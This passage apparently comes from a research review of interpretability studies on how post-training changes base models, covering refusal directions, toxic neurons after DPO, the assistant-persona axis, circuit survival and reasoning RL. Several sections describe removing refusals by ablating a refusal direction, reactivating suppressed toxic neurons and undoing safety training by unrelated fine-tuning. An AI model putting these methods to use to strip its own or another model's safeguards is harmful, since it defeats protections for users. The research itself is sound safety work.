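| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat, added on harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has limited use afterwards. That is a fair summary for Llama Instruct and Gemma but too pessimistic for Qwen, where ablating the base direction removed most refusals. Adding the base direction worked less well, possibly because the vector was too short. Du and colleagues added each vector at its extracted length, which affects addition but not ablation, since ablation depends only on the vector's direction.

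In Llama, the base and Instruct directions had a very low cosine similarity, but some of the difference may come from token position. Du and colleagues chose the most effective position for each model separately, which was the fourth token from the end of the prompt for the base model and the last token for the Instruct model. Another problem is that ablating the base direction had little effect even in the base model, where it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 per cent, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 per cent.

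They suggest that DPO made the Instruct model harder to push into refusing than the SFT model. Comparing these two models can't settle that, because different developers trained them from the same base, and the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model.

### Refusal in the other direction

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concluded that chat training in the Qwen and Gemma families reinforces a refusal mechanism that already exists in the base models. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 per cent on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusals above 88 per cent. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals.

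Most of their tests moved the direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues moved it from the base model to the chat model. The results can differ even if refusal works the same way in both models, because a difference in means also includes the effect of the requests' topic. Suppose refusing adds 10 units along one direction in both models, and a harmful topic adds 5 units along another. The difference in means is then 10 units of refusal and 5 of topic for a chat model that refuses every harmful request, but 2 units of refusal and 5 of topic for a base model that refuses a fifth of them.

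Ablating the chat model's vector removes all 10 units of refusal from a refused request in either model, while ablating the base model's vector leaves 6.9 units. Adding the base model's vector contributes only 2 units of refusal, compared with 10 for the chat model's vector. A researcher who tested only the base model's vector in the chat model could conclude that the mechanism had changed, when the vector was just a poor estimate of the direction.

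This would reconcile the two findings on Gemma, although neither team tested the explanation. The explanation may not cover LLaMA 1. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablating the chat model's direction removed refusals, but ablating the base model's did not, which matches what Du and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. But ablation also failed in the LLaMA 1 base model. Steering with the base direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. Chat training may have added a different mechanism in Vicuna.

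LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three whose web data all predates ChatGPT's release. The pretraining data of Qwen and Gemma could include ChatGPT's refusals, and commenters on the post pointed out that their developers may also have used filtered or synthetic text. Some of what looks inherited from ordinary pretraining could therefore come from assistant-style text in the pretraining data. Leaked refusals can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests.

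Refusal may not be a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four directions that produce different styles of refusal, and Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder and found refusal latents with different triggers. Two teams that each extract a single refusal direction, but from different prompts, may therefore be comparing different mixtures of several directions.

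### Whole dictionaries

SAEs give a broader test because they cover thousands of directions at once. Du and colleagues note that an SAE trained on a base model can reconstruct the activations of its chat version. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a prediction loss of 1.70 on ordinary text. Replacing its layer 16 activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model raises the loss to 1.78, and using the base model's SAE raises it to 1.80. Setting those activations to zero raises it to 10.37.

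The base SAE is less faithful than these losses suggest. It explains 61 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 per cent for the chat model's own SAE. Both figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1 per cent of tokens and are mostly the marker that opens a text. When those tokens are included, the base SAE explains only 32 per cent. Further training on five million tokens brings it back to 65 per cent, whereas training a new SAE takes 800 million tokens.

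In Gemma 1 2B, the base SAE failed on the chat model, raising its loss from 3.1 to 10.1. Chat training had changed that model's weights unusually much. When a base SAE does transfer, that is good evidence that most of the residual stream keeps its format. This is consistent with the poor transfer of refusal, because an SAE can preserve nearly everything that matters for predicting web text and still miss one direction that matters for harmful requests.

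### Toxicity after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT2-medium, a small model that predates chat assistants, to avoid toxic text. The training removed the toxic behaviour but not the parts of the model that produced it.

An MLP layer can be written as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

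A neuron's key vector k determines when it is active, and its value vector v is what it then adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Several promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one such vector at the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

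DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 through many tiny changes in earlier layers, which added up to an offset in the residual stream that made the toxic neurons less active. The key and value vectors of those neurons hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the score returned to 0.458. For example, if the offset had reduced the dot product of the residual stream x and a key vector k from 2 to 0.2, multiplying k by ten would restore it to 2.

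The reversal proves that the toxic vectors still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes that explanation. In experiments on several models, setting the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activity and letting the other neurons respond reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore come from elsewhere in the network. Both studies are consistent with the toxic vectors surviving DPO, but Lee and colleagues' account of how DPO bypasses them is incomplete.

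### The assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined whether the assistant's character is also a direction, and whether base models have it. They had three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main axes along which the roles differed.

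In Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the first axis ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was close to one end of this axis and near the middle of the other axes. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen usually claimed to be a person, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between the two. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreak prompts.

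When the base version of Gemma 2 27B was given the answers that the chat version had written in different characters, its main axes were nearly identical to the chat version's. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it processes text about them. Both versions processed the same text, so this doesn't show that the base model would produce these characters itself.

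Lu and colleagues also used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With steering towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly reflects helpful human characters learned in pretraining and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

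That is plausible, but the steering again used a direction from the chat model on the base model. In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction passed a test of transfer from chat to base but did badly from base to chat, so an axis extracted from a base model may still fail to control the chat model's persona.

### Whether the results support a rule

| Property | From base to chat | From chat to base |
|---|---|---|
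| Representations of facts | Patching almost always works | Patching often fails |
| Truthfulness | Probes and steering work as well as the chat model's own | Not reported |
| Refusal | Poor in Llama 3.1 Instruct, Gemma 2 and Vicuna, better in Qwen 1.5 | Works in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, only partly in LLaMA 1 |
| Toxicity | Value vectors survive but are less active | Not reported |
| Assistant persona | Not reported | Similar axes, and steering has related effects |

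Truthfulness has carried over best and refusal worst. Directions can survive even when developers deliberately train the related behavior. The main axis of the assistant persona seems to predate persona training, and the toxic vectors survived training aimed directly at toxicity. So the idea that post-training preserves what a model needs to predict text and changes what developers deliberately train doesn't fully explain which directions carry over.

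Five properties are too few to establish a general rule, and researchers chose them partly because they were already known to correspond to directions. The toxicity result of Lee and colleagues comes from one small model, and the truthfulness results come from two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. None of the chat models in these comparisons had been through the long reasoning RL used to train current models. In models that have, the direction for backtracking is better studied.

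The gap between truthfulness and refusal may also come partly from how each is measured. Researchers can sort statements into true and false without using the base model's behaviour, but a model that seldom refuses yields few examples of refusal. A fairer test would compare harmful requests that the base model refused with harmful requests that it answered, which would remove most of the difference in topic. It would also use the same token position in both models and scale the two vectors to the same length. If the base direction then controlled refusal in Llama 3.1 Instruct and Gemma 2, little evidence would remain that chat training replaces the refusal direction.

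## How fine-tuning changes circuits

A direction can carry over from a base model to a chat model even if different heads write and read it. To find out whether the heads and their connections also survive, researchers have to trace a circuit in both models. Prakash and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B on the task of naming the object in one of seven boxes. Theirs is still the most thoroughly tested case of a circuit that survives fine-tuning.

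### How the box circuit works

They found the circuit by path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves the rest of the computation alone. They paired each of 300 prompts with a noise prompt that had different objects, box labels and question. They then sent the noise prompt's activations along one path at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

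$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a score of −0.25, and the most negative scores mark the paths that matter most. Starting at the output, they found the heads that affected the answer directly, then the heads that affected those, and worked backwards until they had 90. Dropping the heads that contributed less than 1 per cent left 72, in four groups:

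| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they seem to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Collect information from the statement about that box |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box's label in the question | Find the box's position in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Use the position to attend to the object and copy it |

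A head can belong to several groups, because the count treats it separately at each token position.

Prakash and colleagues tested these roles with pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. For example, the first prompt might put a book in box A, a cup in box B and a computer in box C, and end with a question about box C. The second might put a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, and end with a question about box X. If a group of heads carries the object, patching the group's output from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "document". If the group carries the object's position in the list, the answer should change to "book", the first object in the first prompt.

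By this test, all 40 value fetchers carry the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carry the position. The structure readers matched none of the hypotheses and are named only for where they attend. The position seems to be a count of statements about boxes, since adding unrelated text to the prompt disturbed it less than mentioning extra boxes before the relevant one.

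### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Besides Vicuna-7B, the fine-tuned models were Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which had trained on the same arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, while FLoat's updated all the weights. Prakash and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B's circuit and the new circuits from Goat and FLoat in every model:

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA-7B's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
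|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% | 70% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% | 82% |

Guessing among the seven objects would give 14 per cent, and random circuits of the same sizes scored 2 per cent or less.

The first row shows that in the original LLaMA-7B, without fine-tuning, the 175 heads in Goat's circuit score 11 points higher than the whole model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads push the model away from the right answer, so ablating them helps. If so, much of the 16-point gain from arithmetic training was already available in the base model. But FLoat's circuit adds only 3 points, so the amount already available depends heavily on which heads the search returned.

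The paper describes the new circuits as roughly supersets of the old one, which slightly overstates the overlap. In both Goat and FLoat, 54 of the 72 original heads reappear in the same group, for a containment of 0.75 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.28. Circuits drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads would share only about 4. Of the 18 heads that are not in the same group in Goat, 5 were value fetchers in LLaMA-7B and are now classified as position transmitters. Four of those five are still value fetchers in FLoat, so the difference may come from the circuit search rather than a change in what the heads do.

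When Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching tests in the three fine-tuned models, each group carried the same kind of information as before. The value fetchers had become better at retrieving the right object in all three models.

### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs the same prompt through two models and replaces a head's output in one with the same head's output in the other. The method works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which fine-tuning does not guarantee.

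Patching the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially. The second result is more informative than the first, because the value fetchers act near the end of the computation and their outputs already include the benefit of any earlier improvements in the fine-tuned model. With the position transmitters patched, LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers used positional information from the fine-tuned model, and they found the right object more often than they did with LLaMA-7B's own positional information. Arithmetic training had therefore kept the format of the positional information and improved its quality.

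This study offers more kinds of evidence that circuits persist through fine-tuning than any other single study. It shows that the same attention heads keep the same roles in a real language model after two kinds of fine-tuning, and that the base model can use the fine-tuned model's activations.

This evidence also has limits beyond the single task. None of the fine-tuning was aimed at box questions, and the base model already answered two thirds of them correctly, so training put little direct pressure on the circuit to change. The search covered only attention heads and left every MLP in place, so it would miss any change in the MLPs. The circuit is also incomplete. Removing all the value fetchers leaves the full LLaMA-7B with 19 per cent accuracy but the circuit with none, so heads outside the circuit can do part of the job. Finally, with only one circuit per model, there is no measure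 of how much the circuits from repeated searches of the same model would overlap.

### Wrappers around retained abilities

A circuit can also survive while the model's answers change. Jain and colleagues describe such a model as a composition of two functions:

$$\text{output} = g(f(x))$$

In a letter-counting experiment, f counts the letter a. Fine-tuning leaves f unchanged and adds a wrapper g, a shortcut that adds one to f's count to get the number of b's.

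Deleting a few neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*. This recovery alone would be weaker evidence, because the search selected neurons for that effect. But deleting them also made the model worse at counting *b*, the newer ability. The small number of neurons and the damage to the newer ability together suggest that fine-tuning made a small addition and left the original computation intact.

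They also varied how often the model had to count b in pretraining. When b was the target in 30 per cent of the counting examples, fine-tuned models learned to count b properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut. When it was the target in 0.1 per cent, they mostly relied on the shortcut. Retraining on a then restored the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps in the 30 per cent models and about 3,000 in the 0.1 per cent models. A control model that had originally learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to learn a. For the wrapped ability, 3,000 steps against 4,500 is a modest advantage, so the deletion result is stronger evidence.

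The circuit in a second set of models was known in advance because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. The original model attended only to the letter a. After fine-tuning to count b with a small learning rate, it still attended to a. The attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was larger and the shortcut was removed from the data.

The story-writing models' head start in relearning plot twists did not last. After 3,000 steps, the control wrote twists in 81 per cent of its stories, level with the fine-tuned models. Jain and colleagues warn that people could remove a model's safety training in the same way, by fine-tuning it on something unrelated. None of their experiments involved safety training, though toxic neurons that survive DPO are a similar case.

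### Rewiring between surviving parts

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had mostly used tasks the base model could already do, so fine-tuning may have had little to do except enhance existing mechanisms. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly, such as continuing a number sequence. Fine-tuning could raise accuracy from 16 to 93 per cent.

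They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit of 5 per cent of the edges from each. They then counted the edges that joined or left the circuit between each checkpoint and the next. If these counts are c₁ to cₙ, and the first circuit has E edges, the change rate is

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,E}$$ The same formula gives a rate for nodes, which are the heads and MLPs. On three tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA gave the same pattern.

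Part of that ratio follows from how changes are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head that replaces five of its ten edges adds ten edge changes, five removals and five additions, but no node changes. The change rate also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and returns, and it includes edges that cross the cut-off because of tiny changes in score.

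A training experiment suggests that the edge changes are not all noise. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers with the most edge changes. Accuracy on number sequences was 92 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when they chose five layers at random. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, the figures were 83 and 78 per cent. The selected layers also had their own learning rate, which may explain some of the gain.

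Rewiring matters because the same components can compute something different when they are connected differently. Suppose head A sends its output to head B, and B sends its output to head C. After training, A and B both send their output directly to C. All three heads remain, so comparing heads gives a similarity of 1. The two circuits share only one of three distinct edges, so comparing edges gives 0.33. Ablating any of the heads might still ruin the answer, but an explanation in which B transforms A's output would now be wrong.

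The main accuracy test of Prakash and colleagues could not have detected changed connections among the circuit's 72 heads, because it ablates heads outside the circuit and leaves all of those connections in place. Their tests of each group's role, however, make a thorough reorganisation unlikely. Wang and colleagues show that fine-tuning changes the connections in a circuit, but they have no equivalent tests of what the changed connections do, so the new circuit may still carry out the same algorithm.

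### Anchoring circuits before and after instruction tuning

A transfer test can show whether changed edges matter. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran one on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. They gave 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of X's.

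Their measure, m, is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer that matches the irrelevant number. Anchoring lowers m. For each model and each kind of anchor, they used EAP-IG to rank the edges by their effect on m and kept the top 5 per cent.

The circuits in the base and instruction-tuned models shared 64 to 66 per cent of their edges. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71 per cent, and random circuits of this size would share 5 per cent. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than replacing a low anchor with a high one did.

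For the transfer test, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside a chosen circuit C with activations from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the difference between the two prompts the circuit preserved:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where N is the whole model and ∅ is a circuit with no edges. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole difference, and a higher score means that it overshoots. "Counterpart" below means the other version of the same model, base or instruction-tuned:

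| Model and anchor | Its own circuit | Its circuit for the other anchor | Counterpart's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen Instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama Instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen Instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
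| Llama Instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random edges scored about zero. Owusu and colleagues conclude that small circuits transfer less reliably across instruction tuning than across anchors. The low-anchor results support this. The Qwen base model's score falls from 0.92 with its own circuit to 0.29 with the instruction-tuned model's circuit. The two circuits share about two thirds of their edges, so the edges that differ must include important ones. But with high anchors, a model does about as well with its counterpart's circuit as with its own circuit for the other anchor.

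Some of the failures may be noise. Llama Instruct's own circuit for low anchors scores only 0.41, half the score of its circuit for high anchors, so the ranking evidently missed some of the edges that matter. Larger circuits transfer much better. Averaged over circuits of every size, up to the whole model, circuits from a model's counterpart scored 0.90 to 0.99, and the model's own circuits scored 0.92 to 0.97. High averages are easy to reach, because large circuits dominate the average and even random edges score about 0.25. The result still suggests that instruction tuning mainly changed which edges matter most, within a larger set that both versions use.

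### Bias circuits after debiasing

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) report the widest range of results in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They studied how models continue a text more positively after "we" than after "they". In four models, they identified the 300 edges with the most influence on positive continuations about the ingroup, on negative ones about the outgroup, and on the two combined. They then fine-tuned the models, either with instruction examples and DPO to reduce the bias or, as a control, on the complete works of Shakespeare.

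In GPT-2 Small, all three circuits kept 98 per cent of their edges after debiasing. In Llama-3 8B, the ingroup circuit kept none.

It is doubtful that debiasing replaced a mechanism entirely, although the second figure alone suggests it did. Llama-3's combined circuit kept 84 per cent of its edges through the same training. In Llama-2 7B, the ingroup circuit kept only 2 per cent of its edges after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, so training on text unrelated to group bias can have nearly the same effect. The circuits also explain the behaviour poorly. When Prama and colleagues kept only the top 30 edges, the bias score was off by 61 to 86 per cent of its full value, depending on the model and the kind of bias. A list of 300 edges should account for more of the behaviour, but it is unclear how much.

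The edges are not specific to bias either. Patching the top 1 per cent of them in Llama-3 reduced the bias score by 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random edges, but it also badly damaged the model's general language ability. An edge could therefore stay in the circuit because the model needs it for language in general.

Prama and colleagues take the 98 per cent overlap for GPT-2 Small to mean that debiasing can reduce a behaviour without changing which edges matter most. If so, training must have altered how strongly those edges act or what they carry, and the high overlap is little evidence of whether the bias remains.

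### What predicts whether a circuit survives

Much of the spread in results probably comes from how the circuits are compared. Heads appear to survive better than edges, and large circuits better than small ones. Owusu and colleagues kept 5 per cent of all edges, whereas the 300 edges in the bias study are 0.9 per cent of the total in GPT-2 Small and 0.06 per cent in Llama-3. When so few edges are kept, slight changes in score can replace much of the list. But in the anchoring study, circuits built from edges scored higher, averaging 0.92 to 0.97 across all sizes, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for circuits built from nodes. Comparisons of heads may look stable partly because they describe the computation coarsely.

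The evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning changes circuits more in larger models. The bias circuits changed least in the smallest model, and Wang and colleagues found the most turnover in the largest of three models they compared. But both comparisons mix model families, and Prama and colleagues warn against inferring a scaling law from theirs. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters kept most of their circuits in the box and anchoring studies, and Tigges and colleagues found that circuits were more stable in larger models during pretraining.

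There is better evidence that the base model's existing ability matters, because Jain and colleagues controlled that ability directly. Their models built on an ability that was already well practised, but tended to put a wrapper around a related ability when practice was scarce. The difference between the results on the box task and the arithmetic tasks is consistent with this, but those two studies also compared different units. Wang and colleagues report that the nodes stayed largely the same even on the arithmetic tasks.

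The effect of the training objective is the hardest to judge. Debiasing changed GPT-2 Small's circuits less than fine-tuning on Shakespeare did. In GPT-2 Large, the outgroup circuit survived debiasing fairly well but kept only 10 per cent of its edges after fine-tuning on Shakespeare. Learning rate made a clear difference in the letter-counting models, and it could easily hide an effect of the objective when two training runs use different rates. None of these five studies includes reasoning RL. However, the circuit analysis that Hu and colleagues cite found far fewer new heads under GRPO than under SFT, which is a reason to expect reasoning RL to leave more of a circuit in place than SFT does.

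## Reasoning training that deploys mechanisms the base model already has

Reasoning models check their results, abandon approaches that fail and write much longer solutions than their base models do. If reasoning RL adds few new attention heads, much of this behaviour may come from mechanisms that formed during pretraining but that the base model seldom uses. Researchers have tested this by steering models with directions from a base model, or by training new vectors for the base model, to see whether either method can produce the behaviour of a reasoning model.

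### A backtracking direction from the base model

Reasoning models often write a word such as "Wait" when they backtrack. Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). DeepSeek made this model by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate solutions from its larger R1 model, so the study is about distillation rather than RL.

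The distilled model wrote 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same solutions through both the distilled model and its base model and recorded the residual stream at layer 10. For each model, they averaged the activations on the tokens 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, which usually fall at the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted the model's average activation over the whole set of solutions to get a direction. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

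Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack more, with about the same effect as adding the distilled model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model produced no backtracking.

The base model therefore already has a representation that can prompt the distilled model to backtrack, but the base model's own later layers don't respond to it that way. Fine-tuning kept the representation and changed how later layers use it. A probe for the direction would still work in the distilled model, but a description of the direction's effects in the base model would be wrong for the distilled one.

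The direction does not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, and the resulting scores did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour those words but were less effective for steering. Directions for other kinds of reasoning step also had much less effect, although random noise somewhat increased the use of "Wait".

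The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is present in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several cues. The base model was also reading the distilled model's solutions, so it might represent an approaching change of plan only when it reads such text, not when it writes its own. Their steering tests measure backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they would miss any doubt the base model expresses in other words.

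### How to rebuild a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's whole gain in accuracy over the base model. In a heavily revised version for ICML 2026, they named their method constructive model diffing. It adds a small number of interpretable components to the base model without changing its weights, then measures how much of the accuracy gap to the reasoning model this closes.

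The first step was to sort the reasoning model's sentences into types. The team collected about 430,000 sentences from solutions to exam questions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained an SAE on the averages. This SAE had between 5 and 50 latents, instead of the usual thousands, and at most three could be active for a sentence, so each latent had to cover a broad type of step. A language model then named the types from examples, with labels such as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations".

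When a person labelled 15 of these categories without seeing the model's labels, 8 labels matched and 6 partly matched. The categories also seemed stable across random seeds, as 93 per cent of latents matched at a cosine similarity above 0.7. This test was probably easy to pass, though, because Venhoff and colleagues report that even different latents within one SAE had similarities near 1.

The next step is to train one vector per category. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions, and the team looks for tokens where the base model would have written something else. At each of these, the SAE assigns a category c, and the base model's activation h changes to

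$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(h, c)\, V_c$$

where V is the category's vector and α is a small network that sets its strength. Training adjusts V and α to make the reasoning model's next token more likely.

In the resulting hybrid model, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. Otherwise, the base model continues without an added vector.

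One test problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got this wrong. The hybrid built on it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the correct answer of 17. The hybrid was steered on about 12 per cent of the tokens.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

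$$\frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on mathematics and found a large difference between training methods:

| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only (Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 4 | about 76% | 5–12% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 4 | 11% | 12–24% |
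| Both SFT and RL (QwQ-32B) | 1 | about 20% | 22–29% |

The category vectors also reached a much lower training loss for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

This fits the backtracking result. Ward and colleagues studied one of the four distilled models and found that its base model represented a cue for backtracking but did not act on it.

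### What changed from the October 2025 version

In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported that a hybrid could recover up to 91 per cent of the gap while steering only 12 per cent of tokens. The 91 per cent came from QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where the base model scored 63.4 per cent, the hybrid 84.4 and QwQ-32B 86.4. In the ICML version, the hybrid for QwQ-32B recovers only about 20 per cent of the gap.

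| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by RL | QwQ-32B | Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, with QwQ-32B now classed as mixed |
| What the team trained | Category vectors and one general vector for the style of the solutions | Category vectors and a network that sets their strength |
| How strongly to steer | Try several strengths and keep the token that the reasoning model finds most likely | The network decides from the base model's activation |
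| Prompt for the base model | A request to reason step by step | A plain question and answer format |
| View of distillation | It may mainly teach when to use existing mechanisms | It installs new mechanisms |

In the October version, the reasoning model could choose among several candidate tokens, which gave it considerable influence over the text. The general vector also contributed more to the gain than the headline result suggests. The hybrid for QwQ-32B scored 76.8 per cent with that vector alone, so the categories and their timing accounted for only 7.6 of the 21 points gained. With categories chosen at random, it scored 77.8 per cent, only one point higher than with no categories.

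The results for distilled models changed most between versions. In the October version, hybrids recovered 57 to 58 per cent of the gap on MATH500 for the two largest distilled models. In the ICML version, they recovered an average of 11 per cent across all four distilled models. If changing the method can change the result this much, no single percentage measures how much reasoning a base model contains.

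The RL average also depends on how QwQ-32B is classified. In an earlier ICML abstract, Venhoff and colleagues reported results for nine pairs and counted five of the models as trained by RL. QwQ-32B went through both SFT and RL, so the mixed category describes it more fairly. But if each pair counts equally, including it in the RL group would lower that group's average from 76 to about 65 per cent.

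### How much the reasoning model contributes to the hybrid

The base model writes every token of the hybrid's solution, but the reasoning model runs throughout and signals every point where it would have continued differently. Some of these are points where the base model is about to make a mistake, so the signals can improve the hybrid's score even if the reasoning model never gives the answer.

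The October version argues that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors but not of the signals that switch them on. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens and the hybrid steers 32 of them. Choosing among 15 categories 32 times can carry up to

$$32 \times \log_2 15 \approx 125 \text{ bits},$$

and the choice of which tokens to steer can carry about 160 more. An answer such as 17 needs fewer than ten. The signals probably do not spell out answers, since nothing trained the base model to decode them, but they leave plenty of room for the reasoning model to guide the solution. A more demanding test would choose the timing and category from the base model's activations alone.

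The vectors may do more than switch on an existing mechanism, because they are trained on the reasoning model's text. For the smallest RL model, about 30 per cent of the steered tokens were in the category for declaring an answer. A vector that makes phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is" more likely could raise the score by getting the model to finish properly, without improving its reasoning. Some of the gap between the base and reasoning models might also have closed with a better prompt, since only the reasoning models were told to reason step by step.

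Neither problem obviously explains why RL and distilled models differ, since both groups had the same treatment. The difference might instead come from how far each reasoning model is from its base. RL trains a model on its own outputs, which Shenfeld and colleagues found tends to keep it close to its starting point. The hybrids for RL models steered fewer tokens because the base and RL models disagreed less often. A few corrections may be enough to bring a base model close to the RL model, whether or not the RL model uses the same mechanisms. Distilled models have learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, and 15 or so vectors may be too crude to reproduce that. The 11 per cent result shows that these vectors were not enough, but this is only weak evidence that the missing part is a new mechanism.

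All four RL models also come from one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5 base models. Other researchers have found that these base models reason well even without special prompting. A base model with less mathematics in its pretraining could give a much lower figure.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out better

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know which strategies the model had before RL. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran one with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Select and Improve*. They used arithmetic modulo 11 and gave the numbers 0 to 10 arbitrary names to limit how much the model's knowledge of ordinary arithmetic could help.

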